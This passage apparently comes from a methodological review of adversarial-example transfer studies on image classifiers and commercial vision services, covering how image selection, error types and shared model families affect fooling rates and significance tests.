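Other recent tests used too few images to rank attacks with similar success rates. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used 50 images and a ViT-B source model. Against Baidu, its attack succeeded on 86% of the images and the next best attack on 78%, a difference of four images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* used 60 images on Baidu, so its reported lead of at least 5 percentage points could be as few as three images.

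Targeted attacks on services have improved much more clearly. *S4ST* (2024) tested 100 images and five target labels on Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu, and counted a success only if the service returned the chosen label or a listed equivalent. The average success rate was 69.6% with a single ResNet-50 source model and 91.7% with an ensemble. On Baidu, clean images scored 0% under the same criterion, so the lists of equivalent labels did not produce false successes there. The newest tests use commercial models that handle both images and text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

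## How test images, error types and shared models affect the results

Some recent tests on commercial services used only 50 or 60 images. The larger ImageNet matrices use at least 1,000, but their fooling rates can still depend on which images the researchers chose. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect with seven models: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and ViT-L. They used the 19,025 validation images (38% of the validation set) that all seven models label correctly.

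The researchers attacked every image with PGD, MI-FGSM and C&W. PGD and MI-FGSM ran for 50 iterations with a budget of 38/255. Each attack pushed the image towards a random wrong label and, if it failed, tried again with another label, up to five times. At every iteration they tested the image on the other six models and kept the smallest change that worked. An ordinary transfer matrix uses only the final image, so this procedure gives an attack more chances to succeed. Over the 42 ordered pairs, PGD transferred in 22% of cases, C&W in 14% and MI-FGSM in 67%.

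### Random samples of 1,000 images

Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 1,000 of the images at random, recalculated the fooling rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the PGD results for each target paired with the source that fooled it most often. The last two columns are averages for the tenth of the images that should be hardest to attack and the tenth that should be easiest.

| Source → target | Lowest sample | Average | Highest sample | Hardest tenth | Easiest tenth |
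|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 28.1% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 41.2% | 47.8% | 54.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 27.2% | 33.6% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 29.4% | 35.2% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 21.3% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 5.4% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 61.7% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
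| ViT-B → ViT-L | 38.7% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 27.5% | 72.8% |

The paper's headline figure is a difference of up to 12.5 percentage points between samples, although the gap for AlexNet attacking SqueezeNet is 13.6. Both gaps are between the two most extreme samples out of 10,000. A rate near 48% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone should put the extremes about 12 points apart. A single random sample will usually give a rate within 3 points of the rate for the full set.

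Random sampling can therefore reorder cells with similar rates, but not cells whose rates are far apart. For example, the lowest rate at which ViT-L fooled ViT-B in any sample was higher than the highest rate at which ViT-B fooled ViT-L. Using the same images in every cell also partly protects comparisons between cells, because an unusually easy sample raises most of the rates together, which changes the overall mean more than the source and target effects. Studies that select separate images for each pair, as Mahmood and colleagues did, lose some of this protection.

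### Hard images and easy ones

Choosing images by a rule can change the results far more. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the ratio of a model's second-highest probability to its highest. A ratio near 1 means that the model almost chose a different label. The correlation between this ratio and the number of model pairs across which an image's adversarial examples transferred was 0.58 for PGD and 0.42 for MI-FGSM.

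On the hardest tenth of the images, examples made on ViT-L fooled ViT-B 52.6% of the time and AlexNet only 1.7%. On the easiest tenth, they fooled AlexNet slightly more often than ViT-B. The source effect cannot explain this reversal because the source is the same. A matrix built from confidently labelled photographs would show a strong ViT block, while one built from borderline photographs might show none. However, the formula does not specify which model supplies the probabilities. If the target does, the hardest tenth for AlexNet contains different photographs from the hardest tenth for ViT-B.

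Studies commonly use only images that every model labels correctly. This also favours photographs that are easy to classify, which are probably harder to attack. Adding a weak network such as AlexNet to a collection could therefore lower the fooling rate between two strong networks.

Ozbulak and colleagues also tried random noise and uniform brightness shifts within the same perturbation limit. For 9,615 of the images, at least one of these changes caused at least one model to mislabel the image. PGD examples made from those images transferred much more often than examples made from the other 9,410. Each image was tested with several noise samples on seven models, so one noise sample on one model would cause far fewer errors.

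Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of targets. With ViT-L as the source, PGD fooled ViT-B about twice as often as it fooled AlexNet, but MI-FGSM fooled AlexNet more often than ViT-B (94.2% against 84.6%). Successful MI-FGSM examples changed the images more than twice as much as successful PGD examples, measured by the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm, and AlexNet may be especially vulnerable to large changes. However, seven targets kept their order in the comparison of momentum and variance tuning described earlier.

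### Errors that land on similar labels

A fooling rate counts all wrong labels equally. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined which labels the fooled models predicted. It used the same seven models and 19,025 images, and analysed 289,244 PGD and C&W examples that had transferred.

In 71.1% of errors, the wrong label was already among the model's top five for the unaltered photograph. The correct label ranked first, so these errors involved only four wrong labels per photograph. Four labels picked at random from the 999 wrong ones would receive 0.4% of the errors on average.

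ImageNet arranges its labels in a hierarchy, which makes it possible to measure how often a wrong label falls in the same group of related things as the correct one. The last column below gives the share expected if wrong labels were picked at random.

| Group of the true label | Labels in group | Errors within group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 410 | 90.0% | 41% |
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
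| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1% |

When models misclassify images of mechanisms, they almost never predict another class in the mechanism group, but 63.8% of these errors are still one of the four runner-up classes. This is probably because models confuse things that look alike, and things with related meanings do not always look alike.

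The attack procedure probably raises these shares. The researchers saved the smallest change that fooled a model, which favoured images just past a decision boundary, where the model tends to predict the runner-up class. An attack that makes the largest change allowed might push more images towards unrelated labels.

Whether a fooling rate overstates the harm depends on what the classifier is for. Mistaking one breed of dog for another, which accounts for 16% of all transfers in this dataset, hardly matters in an app that sorts holiday photographs. But confusing two similar road signs could cause a crash. Transfer also succeeded more often on canine images (25% of attempts) than on all other images (17%), so a test set with many dogs will produce higher fooling rates and milder errors.

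Counting only the more serious errors can also change which targets look vulnerable. The rates in the next table are calculated from Ozbulak and colleagues' counts for photographs of living things. Each is a share of 112,680 attempts (9,390 images × 6 sources × 2 attacks).

| Target | All errors | Errors outside the top five | Label is not a living thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 36.6% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
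| VGG-16 | 22.7% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| AlexNet | 21.2% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 14.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| ViT-B | 12.4% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ViT-L | 8.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

ViT-B is the second-hardest target by total errors, but the second-easiest by the number of living things it labels as something else. AlexNet moves in the opposite direction on the top-five count, from third place to last. ViT-L does well on all three measures, so the ViTs' resistance does not depend only on how errors are counted, but the gap between ViT-B and the convolutional networks depends heavily on the kind of error.

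### Why 306 cells are not 306 observations

Ozbulak and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of adversarial examples but only seven models. More images make the estimate for each pair of models more precise but add no information about other networks. The number of models therefore limits how well the study can answer questions such as whether accurate models are harder targets.

In an 18-model matrix, each network is the source in 17 cells and the target in another 17, so one unusual network can distort 34 of the 306 cells. Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007), in *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions*, discuss the same problem in tables of relations between people. They warn that ordinary significance tests on such tables can indicate a nonexistent effect more than half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

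The size of the problem is easy to calculate. With *N* independent data points, a correlation *r* is significant at the 5% level if

$$|r|>\frac{t^{*}}{\sqrt{N-2+t^{*2}}}$$

where *t*\* is the critical value of the *t* distribution with *N* − 2 degrees of freedom, about 2 for large samples.

| What counts as a data point | *N* | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell of an 18-model matrix | 306 | 0.11 |
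| Every model in that matrix | 18 | 0.47 |
| Every target in an eight-target table | 8 | 0.71 |

Such a matrix has only 18 clean-accuracy values, one per model, so these should be compared with the 18 target effects. A correlation of 0.3 would look convincing by the first threshold but fall well short of the second. Among the eight-target correlations calculated from Awad and colleagues' data, the 0.87 for DenseNet-121 passes the third threshold, but the 0.54 for ViT-Tiny does not.

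Other questions, such as whether similar models gain less from being combined, are about pairs and can't be reduced to a single value per model. Shi and Ding (2024), in *Asymptotic theory for the quadratic assignment procedure*, analyze a case where each cell is the sum of one value from each of its two models. If two such tables for the same *n* models are unrelated, the correlation between them has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, regardless of the number of pairs.

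For the 69 models of Hwang and colleagues, that standard error is 0.12, but it would be 0.02 if their 2,346 pairs were independent. Their correlation of −0.32 between similarity and the benefit of an ensemble is therefore 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than about 15. The relationship is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the tiny p-value.

### Shuffling the model labels

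A permutation test avoids the need for a formula. Dekker and colleagues describe the version for square tables, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the statistic of interest, such as the correlation between a transfer matrix and a table showing which models share a family.
2. Shuffle the model names on one of the tables, moving each model's row and column together.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
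4. Repeat for every possible order, or for 1,000 to 10,000 random ones. The p-value is the share of orders that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

Moving whole rows and columns keeps each model's cells together. A model that is easy to fool stays easy to fool under its new name, so the shuffled tables have the same dependence between cells as the original. Shuffling the 306 cells separately would remove that dependence and make chance results look rarer than they are.

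The five networks tested by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, three of which are ResNets, provide a small example. After removing the source and target effects, the six cells between the ResNets average 2.3 points higher than expected. The five network names can be shuffled into 120 orders, but these give only ten different choices of which three networks to label "ResNets". The nine incorrect choices give averages from −1.2 to 1.4 points, so the correct one ranks first out of ten, for a p-value of 0.1.

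That is the lowest p-value this test can give with five networks, so no family effect could have been significant here, however large. With 18 models, there are 816 ways to choose three, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. In a five-model table, the pair effects among any three models also always add up to the same total as those between the other two. Here both totals are 13.8 points, so the data cannot show whether the ResNets resemble each other or VGG-16 resembles GoogLeNet.

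Shi and Ding prove that the test is exact when whatever determines one table is independent of whatever determines the other. It can be unreliable if the two are related in a way that produces zero correlation. They recommend dividing the correlation by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after each shuffle, which makes the test reliable in large samples even then.

### Models from one family

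The test also assumes that the models are interchangeable. Models from the same architecture family violate this assumption because they tend to have similar accuracy and weaknesses. Shuffling the names one by one scatters the ResNets among the other networks, so the test counts three related models as three separate pieces of evidence.

The 18 networks of Su and colleagues come from seven families. If the networks within each family behaved identically, there would be only seven independent data points, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.75 instead of 0.47 to be statistically significant. The effective number of data points is between 7 and 18, depending on how similar the networks within each family are.

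One way to avoid this problem is to shuffle the network names only within families. In Lei Wu and colleagues' first ImageNet matrix, the larger network was harder to fool in each of three families. If size made no difference, swapping the two names within each family would give eight equally likely outcomes, and the larger network would be harder to fool in all three families in only one of them. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/8, or 0.125. Two more families with the same result would lower it to 1/32, or about 0.03, whereas more ResNets would add much less evidence.
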